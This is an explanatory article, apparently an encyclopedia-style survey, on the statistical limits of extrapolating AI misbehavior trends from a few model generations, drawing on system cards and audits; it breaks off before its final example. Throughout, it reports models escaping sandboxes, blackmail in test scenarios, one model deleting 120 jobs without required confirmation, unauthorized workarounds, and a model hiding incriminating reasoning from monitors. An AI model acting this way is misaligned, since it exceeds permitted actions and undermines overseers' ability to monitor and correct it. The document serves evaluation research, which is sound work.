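# Statistical limits of fitting trends to a handful of frontier model generations

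## What it means to fit a trend across model generations

Fitting a trend across model generations means fitting a line or curve to the scores of a developer's successive AI models, one score per model, and extending it to predict the score of a model that nobody has built yet. Economists do the same with quarterly output, and epidemiologists with weekly case counts. In AI safety, the score usually measures some kind of misbehavior, such as deceiving a user or cheating on a task, and the goal is to learn whether far more capable models will behave better or worse than today's.

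Readers often infer a trend that nobody has explicitly fitted, after a few announcements that a company's new model misbehaves less than the last one. Typically, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) that its Sonnet 5 model had a lower overall rate of undesirable behaviors than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. Jan Leike of Anthropic, in *Alignment is not solved*, and the computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), have observed more generally that models are becoming more aligned, meaning roughly that they do more of what their developers and users intend.

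### Where the points come from

Most of the scores come from system cards, the documents developers publish with their models to report capability and safety tests. They can be long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, has more than 190 pages.

The simplest score in such a document is a misbehavior rate, the share of test runs in which a model does a specified unwanted thing. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computer environment meant to be sealed off, and counted how often each model used credentials or files outside it. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 went outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.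 All of this testing gives someone fitting a trend to the Mythos models three data points.

An automated audit produces a different kind of score. One AI model, the investigator, tries to draw misbehavior out of another, and a third model, the judge, scores the transcripts. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran each of about 1,600 scenario descriptions twice, for about 3,200 sessions per model. The investigator could write the target's instructions, play the part of its users, invent tools and their results, and rewind a conversation to try another approach. The judge scored every transcript on several dozen dimensions, with 10 as the worst score for a misbehavior. The charted score is the average over all sessions. It has no natural unit because it depends heavily on which scenarios the testers wrote, so Anthropic treats the scores as useful mainly for comparing one model with another. When it released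 Petri, a public tool for such audits, Anthropic called turning behavior into numbers "inherently reductive."

Running more sessions on each model makes its average more precise but does not add points to the trend. A developer who ran three million sessions on each of four models would still have only four points to fit a line through.

A model generation is one of a developer's successive flagship releases, and it counts as one data point in a trend. The order of releases is not always clear. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, Sonnet 5.5 on September 28, and the paired Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, each with its own system card. These belong to parallel product lines, so anyone fitting a trend has to decide which release followed which, and that decision can reverse the direction of a step. In an automated audit, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse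 than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behavior and better than Mythos 5, so misaligned behavior rises if Opus 5 is treated as the previous generation and falls if Mythos 5 is.

### An invented series, and a line through it

Real series have all these complications at once, so it helps to start with an invented one that has none of them. A developer has released four flagship models and run the same test on each. The misbehavior rates were 16%, 9%, 5% and 2%.

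To summarize the fall, a statistician would usually begin with a regression line, the straight line that passes as close as possible to all the points together. The usual method, least squares, picks the line that minimizes the sum of the squared residuals, where each residual is the observed value minus the value on the line. Squaring stops misses above the line from canceling misses below it, and it makes one large miss add more to the sum than several small ones with the same total size.

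With the generation number on the horizontal axis, the average generation is 2.5 and the average rate is 8%. The slope is the sum of the products of each point's two distances from those averages (−23), divided by the sum of the squared horizontal distances (5). That comes to −4.6, so the line falls 4.6 percentage points per generation:

rate = 19.5 − 4.6 × generation

| Generation | Misbehavior rate (invented) | Change from previous, in points | Value on the line | Residual, in points |
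|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | | 14.9% | +1.1 |
| 2 | 9% | −7 | 10.3% | −1.3 |
| 3 | 5% | −4 | 5.7% | −0.7 |
| 4 | 2% | −3 | 1.1% | +0.9 |

The line passes within 1.3 percentage points of all four rates. The usual summary of such a fit is R-squared, the share of the variation in the rates that the line accounts for. The squared residuals add up to 4.2, and the squared distances of the four rates from their average add up to 110, so R-squared is 1 − 4.2/110, or about 0.96. A value of 1 would mean that every point lay exactly on the line.

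A high R-squared on four points is easy to overinterpret, because R-squared describes the fit to points already in hand. With only two points it is always 1, provided the two scores differ, because a straight line can pass through any two points. Fits to larger sets of real models look much messier. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) uses a regression across 34 models to relate their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, to their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. It reports a correlation of 0.72, which corresponds to an R-squared of about 0.52, with a typical error of 8.2 points. A closer fit to four points does not make them a better basis for forecasting than 34 points with more scatter.

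The residuals in the table also show that the two end points lie above the line and the two middle points lie below it, as they would if the trend were curved. The rate fell by 7 points, then 4, then 3, but it is hard to tell from three steps whether the decline is really slowing or the pattern is due to chance.

So far the line only describes models that exist. Extrapolation uses a fitted curve to predict outside the range of the data it was fitted to. For generation 5 the line gives 19.5 − 23, or −3.5%, and for generation 8 it gives −17.3%. A misbehavior rate can't be negative, so a straight line with an R-squared of 0.96 yields an impossible forecast one step past the data. A forecaster can fix this by stopping the line at zero or by choosing a curve that levels off above zero. Both fixes are reasonable, but the choice between them comes from the forecaster, and they give different answers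 about how much misbehavior remains, which may be what matters for a very capable model.

What can we say about generation 5, the next model, and generation 8, four releases after the last one tested?

### Four difficulties

Extrapolating a trend across model generations is difficult because there are few observations, the recipe changes with each generation, no known mechanism determines the shape of the curve, and the target lies far outside the observed range.

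Observations are scarce because developers release few flagship models, and researchers comparing generations can only use the models that exist. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) compares generations using four major-version transitions, one each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The newer model had the lower, and so better, score on 26 of 30 comparisons. These are not 30 independent observations, because they come from taking several measurements on each of the four pairs of models.

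Tests also change faster than models accumulate. In the summer of 2025, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, used an automated audit with 250 starting prompts and Claude Opus 4 as judge, and warned that the absolute values of the scores were not meaningful. By the Opus 5 audit a year later, Anthropic had about 1,600 scenarios, a different judge (Mythos 5), real tools running in sandboxed computers, and two new dimensions of misbehavior. Tests also become less useful as models improve on them. After reporting substantial progress on its original blackmail scenarios, in which models had threatened people in simulated companies, Anthropic published new scenarios to look for similar failures elsewhere. These changes are reasonable because outdated tests are poor at finding problems, but each revision begins a new data series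 unless the developer reruns older models on the new version. Anthropic does this for some of them. The headline audit comparison for Opus 5 also includes Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, for a total of four models from three product lines.

Having only a few model generations would matter less if their results reliably fell close to a smooth path. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they do. AI agents did business with one another by email, and the researchers measured how often each model's messages were misaligned, for example by proposing collusion. The standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of these rates among versions in the same developer's family averaged about 10 percentage points, while the standard deviation among the family averages was about 2. Part of this gap is expected because averages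 vary less than the values that go into them, and some models sent as few as 21 emails, which makes their rates imprecise. Still, if successive versions vary by anything like 10 points, a drop from 9% to 5% is weak evidence of a downward trend.

The changing recipe is a separate problem that more data of the same kind would not fix. The recipe is everything besides scale that goes into making a model, including the data, the architecture, the reinforcement learning (training by reward) and the safety training. Developers change it with every release, often in response to results from the last round of tests. *Alignment is not solved* reports that Anthropic, while preparing Claude Opus 4.5, found and removed a dataset that was making the model unusually aware of being tested, and that the finished model was less test-aware and less misaligned. Changes unrelated to safety can also move the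 scores. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) notes that some models drift on its alignment questions after any further training, even on neutral data, so the researchers had to measure that drift separately before they could attribute a shift to the data they were studying.

If the developer of the invented series added training between generations 2 and 3 that targeted exactly the behavior the test measures, the drop from 9% to 5% reflects one successful fix. The decline would continue only if the developer kept finding equally effective fixes, and the generation number doesn't affect whether that happens. The next real data point will also come from a changed process. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, a news article on the company's plans, reports that Anthropic is postponing the first stage of training for its next generation from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to raise its alignment standards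 before training begins.

There is also no theory that predicts how a model's misbehavior rate changes from one generation to the next. A physicist with four readings from a radioactive sample can forecast the reading eight half-lives later with some confidence, because theory establishes that the decay is exponential and the readings are needed only to estimate its starting level and rate. A misbehavior rate could fall toward zero, level off at 1%, or start rising once models become capable of something new, and nothing known about training rules out any of these in advance.

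A related measure, how often models say they suspect they are being tested, shows that a trend can reverse. In its card for Sonnet 5, published on June 30, 2026, Anthropic reported significantly more of this than in earlier models and called it "a trend worthy of close observation." Less than four weeks later, Opus 5 voiced suspicion less often than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic wrote that the origins of the change were unclear. In November the direction changed again. Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model.

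Capability trends are better measured, but their shape is also open to revision. Anthropic tracks its models on a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It had described the recent rise as a one-time jump. With the 5.2 release, it concluded that a lasting change of slope fitted the scores better (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A jump and a steeper slope can look very similar over the few models just after the break but lead to very different forecasts a few releases later.

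Forecasting further ahead makes all of this worse. The four invented models span three steps, from generation 1 to generation 4. Generation 8 is four steps beyond the last of them, so the forecast covers a longer span than the data. People who care about alignment trends also usually have in mind a model that differs in kind from those on the chart. Leike writes in his essay that developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode," because people can read and understand what current models produce. That ability helps with both testing and training. If testers cannot follow what a future model does, its measured misbehavior rate may no longer mean what the rates for generations 1 to 4 meant, even if it is 0%.

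An analyst naturally starts by collecting scores from the same test and choosing whether the horizontal axis measures release date, generation number or capability. The analyst next finds out what changed in training between releases, then fits the line and calculates the range around its forecast. Fitting other curves to the same points shows how far their forecasts disagree. The analyst then looks for more data and tries the method on old series whose later values are already known. The last step is to write up the result, claiming no more than the earlier steps can support.

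## Deciding which published scores can be compared

Two scores belong in the same series only if an unchanged model would have received the same score both times, apart from random variation. Otherwise, a line fitted to the scores mixes changes in testing with changes in the models.

Developers rarely publish enough to check directly whether two scores are comparable. In practice, the analyst can list the conditions behind each score and compare them with those behind the scores already in the series. If they match, the analyst can add the score. If any condition differs, the analyst should look for a later document in which the developer reports rerunning the older model under the new conditions, and use that result instead of the original. Without a rerun, the analyst has to leave the score out or start a separate series with it.

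| Condition | What to check | How a change can look like a trend |
|---|---|---|
| Test version | Definitions and scoring rules | A wider definition of a misbehavior raises its rate |
| Scenarios | The set of situations, and where they came from | Harder situations raise the rate; ones that resemble the training data lower it |
| Judge model | Which model scores the transcripts, with what instructions | A stricter judge raises the rate; one that misses subtle deception lowers it |
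| Harness | The software around the model, including its tools | New tools create new ways to misbehave, and also raise capability scores |
| Reasoning effort | How long the model may think before it acts | A new setting can move the score in either direction |
| Checkpoint | Which saved version of the model the testers used | An unfinished version may lack the last rounds of safety training |
| Safeguards | Whether separate filters were on | Filters lower the rate while the model stays the same |
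| Number of test items | How many there were, and what counts as one | Rates from short tests jump around by chance |

Anthropic's test of Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, shows how much a measured improvement can depend on the test settings and the way successes are counted. Professional attackers used prompt injection, hiding instructions for the model in material it would read while using a browser, and made ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. With extended thinking on and safeguards off, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5, a fall of 27.8 points. With both off, the rate fell 13.5 points, from 17.8% to 4.30%. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, the rate for Opus 4.8 was already 0.08%, so it had almost no room to fall. Counting the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded gives a fall of 54 points, from 81 of the 129 scenarios to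 11 (thinking on, safeguards off).

All four comparisons are fair because each holds the conditions fixed. But the difference between the models' scores depends so heavily on those conditions that an analyst who took each model's score from a different row could get almost any slope.

Definitions take more patience to check, because a measure often keeps its name when its meaning changes. In its cards for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic defined sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise or validation of bad ideas. For Opus 5, it changed the definition to unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. A model that apologizes too much does worse under the new wording, and Anthropic's staff had noticed unprompted apologies when they tried Opus 5 before its release. Any rise in sycophancy scores between the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 cards might therefore come partly from the addition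 of contrition to the definition.

The models used as judges can also change with little notice. Between the Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 cards, Anthropic replaced all three judges in Petri, its public audit tool, with newer models, for example Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro. The two sets of results are therefore not interchangeable, even though both cards used 362 investigations per model. The earlier card also used an in-development version of Petri and a pre-final snapshot of Opus 4.5. Anthropic expected the finished model to be slightly more aware of being tested and slightly better aligned on some measures.

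The commentary *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* adds the concern that the evaluator models came largely from Opus 4.8's family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. This could affect trends as well as single scores. If successive evaluators share more habits with the models they score, some of those habits will stop counting as faults, and the scores will improve.

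Even an identical test can measure something different in a newer model if that model is better at recognizing tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, found that Opus 4.8 could tell real usage data from synthetic copies of the same tasks 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. If models behave better when they recognize a test, better recognition would lower measured misbehavior even if their treatment of real users stayed the same. This effect may be small for Opus 4.8, whose behavior changed only modestly when Anthropic suppressed its internal signs of recognizing a test.

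Finally, a developer's description of its own test can be wrong, so it is worth reading the changelog before the scores. On June 25, 2026, Anthropic corrected its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The card had described a change in the grading of BenchCAD, a capability benchmark, that the published scores did not yet reflect.

### Anthropic's automated audit from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5

The automated audit changed with every Opus card below, although it is the longest-running alignment test in Anthropic's system cards and so a natural candidate for a trend. A "helpful-only" model is a version without the usual safeguards, which makes it more willing to play an attacker.

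| Card | Sessions per model, scenarios | Investigator and judge | Other changes Anthropic describes | Earlier models in the written comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | About 1,800, from 600 | Sonnet 4.5 in both roles | Better filter for unrealistic situations | Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | About 2,400, from 770 | Helpful-only Opus 4.5 in both roles | Many scenarios and measures new or revised; library of real internal transcripts | Mainly Opus 4.5 |
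| Opus 4.8 | About 2,600, from 1,300 | Mythos Preview and helpful-only Opus 4.7, both in both roles | 23 scenarios built from real sessions | Mainly Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview |
| Opus 5 | About 3,200, from 1,600 | Helpful-only Opus 4.8 and a Mythos model investigate; Mythos 5 judges | 163 scenarios built from real sessions; new measures, such as skipping a required human approval | Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 |

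The audit of Mythos Preview, which came between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, was the first to let the investigator connect a model to real tools on sandboxed computers. Anthropic wrote that it used the "same version of the evaluation" for Opus 4.8. Yet *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method, gives 2,300 sessions and about 1,150 scenarios for the Mythos Preview audit, roughly 150 fewer scenarios than Anthropic used for Opus 4.8. The 23 scenarios that Anthropic mentions adding explain only a small part of the difference. The summary may be imprecise, or "same version" may refer to the software rather than the list of scenarios. Either way, the phrase doesn't prove that scores from the two cards can be compared.

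Anthropic doesn't intend its audit scores to be combined across cards. It updates the grading criteria with each model generation, and for each card it retests older models alongside the new one. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic says it evaluates all of them with the same investigator, judge and instructions. Comparisons within a card are therefore much sounder than comparisons between cards.

These scores still need careful reading. In a partial prefill, the investigator writes the beginning of a model's reply and lets the model finish it. Users of Opus 4.6 can't do this, so Anthropic told the judge to disregard Opus 4.6's prefilled replies on many of the criteria. That is sensible for estimating the risk to the public, but it may make Opus 4.6 look better relative to older models that got no such exemption. Anthropic also checked whether the choice of investigator mattered in the Opus 4.8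 audit. It found no case in which switching investigators would have turned a significant advantage for one model into a significant advantage for the other. The ranking of models therefore looks fairly robust to that choice, even if the scores change.

The audit sections compare models with one another but don't state how far a retested model's score moved from one card to the next. To find out, an analyst has to compare the charts for models that appear in two cards. Opus 4.8, for example, is the new model in its own card and a baseline in the Opus 5 card. Since the model is the same, any difference between its two scores must come from the audit or from chance.

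Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 1.8 in its own card (lower is better). A generation later, the developer retests it on a new audit, where it scores 2.1 and the new model scores 1.9. The two headline scores show a rise in misbehavior from 1.8 to 1.9, but on the later audit it fell from 2.1 to 1.9. Adding 0.3 to every score in the older series corrects the mismatch only if the new audit is harder by the same amount for every model. With two or more retested models, an analyst can at least check whether their scores moved by similar amounts.

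The comparisons that pass these checks show only changes from one model to another. Overall misaligned behavior fell by more than 60% from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 and stayed about level from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 improved on Opus 4.7 on most alignment measures, and Opus 5 scored better than Opus 4.8. Each comparison comes from a single card, and together they are decent evidence that the Opus models have been getting better at Anthropic's audit. But a regression needs scores for all the models on a common scale, which these comparisons don't provide.

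### The launch figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, starts a new series of scores with "a new suite of alignment evaluations." It reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding tool, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as Sol did.

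The overview compares the newer model only with Sol, so there are only two points for a trend. The sample of tasks is large, so the difference between the two models is probably not due to chance. A third point would require OpenAI to run an older model on the same suite or keep the suite for its next model.

Some of the other figures from the same launch were unstable. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of September 3 and found that several numbers had changed within hours. The hallucination rate, the rate at which a model makes things up, changed twice:

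| Copy of the page | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 3, 2:23 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% | 8.0 |
| September 3, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% | 7.4 |
| September 4 | 4.2% | 12.2% | 8.0 |

The improvement from Sol to Astra is nearly the same in each copy, but mixing copies changes it. Taking Sol's rate from the early afternoon copy and Astra's from the evening copy gives a fall of 10.2 points, and the reverse gives 5.2.

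An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact checkpoint, harness and run, and that the company had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. That is plausible, but it means that the noise in a hallucination rate of 4.2% could be about as large as the rate itself. OpenAI gave a more specific reason for the change in Sol's score on an internal version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, from 5.5% to 11.5%. It said the higher figure reflected a level of reasoning that customers can't buy. The choice of harness mattered even more on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, scored Astra at 63% with its standard harness and 99.9% with a more powerful one.

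Some of the changes helped a competitor, including a rise from 56.6% to 58.1% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a health test, so it would be unfair to read all this as manipulation. The more lasting problem is missing documentation. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that Astra's system card doesn't give the number of items in the hallucination test. If there were 500, a model with a true rate of 4.2% would score between about 2.4% and 6.0% in 95% of runs. With 5,000 items, the range would be about 3.6% to 4.8%, and a drop to 2% would need an explanation other than sampling noise.

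### Which results reach the record

Scores can match on every condition in the checklist and still mislead, because people chose which tests to keep running, which results to publish and which checkpoints to release.

Developers tend to retire a test when it saturates, which happens when models do so well that the test no longer distinguishes them. Anthropic built several harder safeguards tests for Opus 4.6 because the old ones were close to that point. Each retired test leaves a series of scores that ends at its best value, and if a later model began failing the test again, nobody would see it. If an analyst gathered twenty of these series, including the one for blackmail, nearly all would slope downward, partly because each series stopped when its test saturated. Rerunning a small sample of retired tests on each new model would fix this with fairly little effort.

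Building a test from earlier models' failures also biases comparisons, because it makes those models look worse than they usually are. A new model with different weaknesses can beat them without being better overall. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic built a sycophancy test from 260 turns in real conversations where earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, and it acknowledges that Opus 4.5's gains may be specific to those contexts. Anthropic also builds some audit scenarios from real sessions that went wrong, so the same caution applies to those scores.

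Some published scores are the highest of several results. Forlini quotes a disclaimer on OpenAI's Astra page that its evaluation scores are "the maximum at any effort." For dangerous capabilities, Anthropic counts the highest score that any snapshot of Opus 4.5 achieved, so as not to underestimate the model. The maximum tends to rise as the number of settings or snapshots grows, so a series of maximums can climb even if the typical score stays flat.

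Omissions are harder to detect from outside. Before publishing the Opus 5 card, Anthropic had its Mythos 5 model compare a draft of the alignment section with internal discussions. Mythos 5 found no misrepresentations in what it checked, but it reported that the draft understated internal measurements of Opus 5 making confident claims and later retracting them, and that it left out how the model behaves when directing other AI agents. Anthropic revised the draft in response. Although this review caught underreported unfavorable results, a developer's own model isn't an independent reviewer. Independent trackers that test many developers' models the same way are less prone to such omissions.

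The most difficult kind of selection happens before release. Anthropic tested Opus 5 throughout the later stages of its training. If a developer tests a checkpoint, adjusts the training, tests again, and releases the first version that does well enough, every model it releases will have good scores. We can't tell from the scores alone why a model passed. Training may have removed the misbehavior, but the model may also have learned to behave well only in the situations the tests cover, or it may recognize the tests, or it may have been lucky.

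Luck is the easiest of these to calculate. Imagine that every checkpoint a developer produces misbehaves in exactly 5% of situations, and that the developer tries each one on 200 fresh scenarios. The measured rate then has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If the developer releases the checkpoint with the lowest measured rate, the rate it publishes will on average be roughly:

| Checkpoints tested | Average published rate | True rate |
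|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 5% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 5% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 5% |

If those four rows were four model generations, the published rate would fall by almost half even though the models were no better. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on scenarios that weren't used to choose it would bring the average back to 5%. Longer tests also help, because luck affects the measured rate much less with thousands of sessions per model, as in Anthropic's audit. But neither more sessions on the same scenarios nor a new batch of very similar ones would reveal a model that has learned to behave well only in that kind of scenario.

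But repeated testing also finds real faults, which developers then fix. Anthropic found that some of Opus 4.7's training, meant to teach business skills and resistance to hostile agents, had contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behavior, so it removed that training for Opus 4.8. In Vending-Bench, a business simulation run by the outside company Andon Labs, Opus 4.8 didn't show the misbehavior that Opus 4.7 had. It also earned less, was easier to scam and negotiated worse deals. These side effects are good evidence that Anthropic had changed how the model behaves in business generally, since there would be no reason to expect worse negotiating if the model had only learned to pass an honesty test.

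Anthropic says in the Opus 5 card that, except where marked, its alignment evaluations don't share tools, prompts or detailed scenario designs with the training process. This makes it less likely that the model memorized the tests, although Anthropic can still use the results to decide what to train next.

I think the reply succeeds as a defense of testing, and much less well as a defense of the trend.

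Developers do fix faults that their own tests reveal, but the published scores mostly measure how well each developer makes those repairs. A score deserves more weight in a series if the developer held the test back until training had ended, or if an outsider ran the test on the final checkpoint, than if the test helped to guide the training.

### What an overall score can hide

Most people who fit an alignment trend will use a composite, such as the audit's overall score for misaligned behavior, because it gives one number per model. A composite can improve while one of the behaviors it covers gets worse. Anthropic found Opus 5 better than Mythos 5 on overall misaligned behavior, but slightly more likely to ignore explicit constraints. In one transcript, Opus 5 read a reminder that deleting data required confirmation in the current turn, treated an earlier request as sufficient confirmation,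 and deleted 120 jobs.

Problems also turn up in tests that the composite leaves out. Opus 4.6 was about level with Opus 4.5 on overall misaligned behavior. But in a separate test of computer tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 used unauthorized workarounds more often than previous models, even when its instructions discouraged them. Similarly, OpenAI reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol on the new suite but harder to monitor, because it's less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning.

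Averaging also hides severity. In Anthropic's example, a model that gives detailed help with chemical weapons 25% of the time might get the same middling score for cooperating with misuse as one that always helps to sabotage a friend's birthday party.

Researchers can summarize many measures with a general factor, a weighted combination that captures as much as possible of what the measures have in common. A measure's loading is how strongly, and in which direction, it moves with the factor. In a study of 37 model behaviors, only self-preservation had a negative loading, so models that scored higher on the general factor tended to score lower on self-preservation.

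A simple average can hide a behavior that is getting worse. If 36 misbehavior scores each fell by 0.2 points on a 10-point scale and the self-preservation score rose by 2 points, the average of all 37 would still fall by 0.14 points. The chart would show a modest improvement, even though self-preservation might be among the behaviors that matter most in a very capable model.

A negative loading describes differences among models and doesn't establish that self-preservation is rising from one generation to the next. In the Opus 5 audit, Opus 5 scored lower on self-preservation than the three comparison models, or within noise of them. Readers can see this only because Anthropic reports the measure separately. An analyst should likewise keep a separate series for each behavior that would matter on its own.

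## Choosing the horizontal axis

After collecting comparable scores, an analyst has to choose a horizontal position for each one. The line through the invented series of 16%, 9%, 5% and 2% used generation numbers, which put the models one unit apart. Release dates, training compute, a capability index or a time horizon would space the same four rates differently, which would change the line's prediction for a future model. The choice also determines whether the line predicts behavior in a given future year or at a given level of capability, whenever a model reaches it.

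| Axis | Question it suits | Data on closed models in 2026 | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release order | How will the next release behave? | Complete, once the analyst has decided which model followed which | Some releases are much bigger steps than others |
| Release date | How will models behave in a given year? | Exact and public | The slope absorbs everything else that changes over the same months |
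| Training compute | What happens if a developer trains the same kind of model on a larger scale? | Mostly outside guesses, because developers rarely disclose it | It misses better data and better methods |
| Capability index | How will a model of a given ability behave? | Estimates for most flagship models, with error ranges | The index is itself a fitted quantity, and its values change |
| Time horizon | How will models behave once they can do week-long tasks? | Estimates for some models, with very wide ranges at the top | Testers lack tasks long enough for the most capable models |

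The calculations below fit the natural logarithm of the misbehavior rate. A rate that falls by the same percentage with every step is a straight line on this scale, and the forecast rate can't go below zero.

### Releases and dates

Plotting models by release order makes every step between them equal. The steps between Anthropic's Opus models were uneven in September 1, 2026 data from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, scores models.

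| Step | Days between releases | Gain in index points |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 to 4.5 | 111 | 5.5 |
| Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 73 | 5.0 |
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 70 | 1.0 |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 42 | 1.8 |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 57 | 3.9 |

The pace of releases has changed as well. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, and that later leaders have held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. Forecasting two years ahead by release order therefore requires guessing how many releases there will be in that time. The invented rate roughly halves with each generation, so three more releases would bring it to about 0.29%, and ten to about 0.0024%.

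Using dates avoids having to guess the number of releases and suits someone planning for a particular year, but many other things also change over time. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) illustrates the problem. The researchers, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, counted public reports of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and of related behavior that falls short of it. They collected about 3.4 million posts from X, used a cheap language model to discard irrelevant ones, and had Claude Opus 4.6 score the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 on the strength of their evidence. After merging duplicates, they found 698 incidents scoring at least 5 between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last.

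The monthly count of posted incidents depends on how much people use AI agents, how often an agent misbehaves per use, and how often a user who notices posts the evidence. A rapid rise in a plot of the count by date therefore doesn't show by itself that models are behaving worse. If use had tripled and users who noticed misbehavior had become 60% more likely to post it, the count would have risen 4.8-fold with no change in the models.

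Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked the count against some background trends. Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so a general increase in complaining probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Neither comparison measures the use of agents, though, and OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, launched during the five months, as did several models built for agentic work. The researchers list more capable models, wider adoption, changed reporting and a changed tendency to misbehave as possible causes. They can't separate these because they have no denominator, the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed and didn't.

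A misbehavior rate from a fixed test has a denominator, so growth in use and reporting doesn't affect it. But its slope per year still combines the effects of greater scale, new training methods, and whatever the developer has learned about passing the test.

### Compute, capability and time horizon

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For models of known size, researchers often estimate it as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where tokens are the word fragments the model reads. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would have taken about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found or estimated compute for 21 of the 26 chat models they studied in *Safetywashing*, many of them open models such as Llama and Mixtral. Developers of closed flagship models mostly don't publish parameter or token counts. The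 formula also covers only the first stage of training, so it leaves out reinforcement learning and any computation a model uses to think before answering.

A capability index gets around the secrecy because anyone with access to a model can run benchmarks on it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

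score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b controls how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The researchers fitted these quantities together to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can therefore be placed on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

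The predicted scores stay the same if we add the same amount to every C and D, or if we multiply every C and D by a positive constant and divide every α by it. The zero and the unit of the scale are therefore conventions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in its public index. A 20-point gain is as large as the gain between those two models, but this doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. The index also uses each model's best score on a benchmark across settings such as thinking effort. If a misbehavior rate comes from a test with little thinking, it is plotted against a capability score that describes the model at its strongest.

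The time horizon's unit is easier to picture. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Its March 2026 estimates came from about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the confidence intervals often spanned a factor of two in each direction. Excluding publicly available tasks cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over 7. The estimates also depend on the shape of the curve METR fits to the results, which researchers dispute.

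Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicts the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well, with an R-squared of 0.85. Using the logarithm instead of the hours themselves can greatly change a forecast. Suppose the four invented models had horizons of 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. A line fitted to the number of doublings predicts a misbehavior rate of 0.29% at 128 hours, while a line fitted to the hours predicts about one run in 400 million. Both lines pass close to all four rates, but the second extrapolates much further relative to its data. The 128-hour horizon is three doublings past the last model, which equals the observed range in doublings, but it is 112 hours past that model, which is eight times the observed range in hours.

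### The same four rates on two axes

The example below uses one set of numbers to compare dates with a capability index as the horizontal axis. The spacings come from GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released between August 2025 and September 2026. The rates are the same invented ones as before and are not based on those models.

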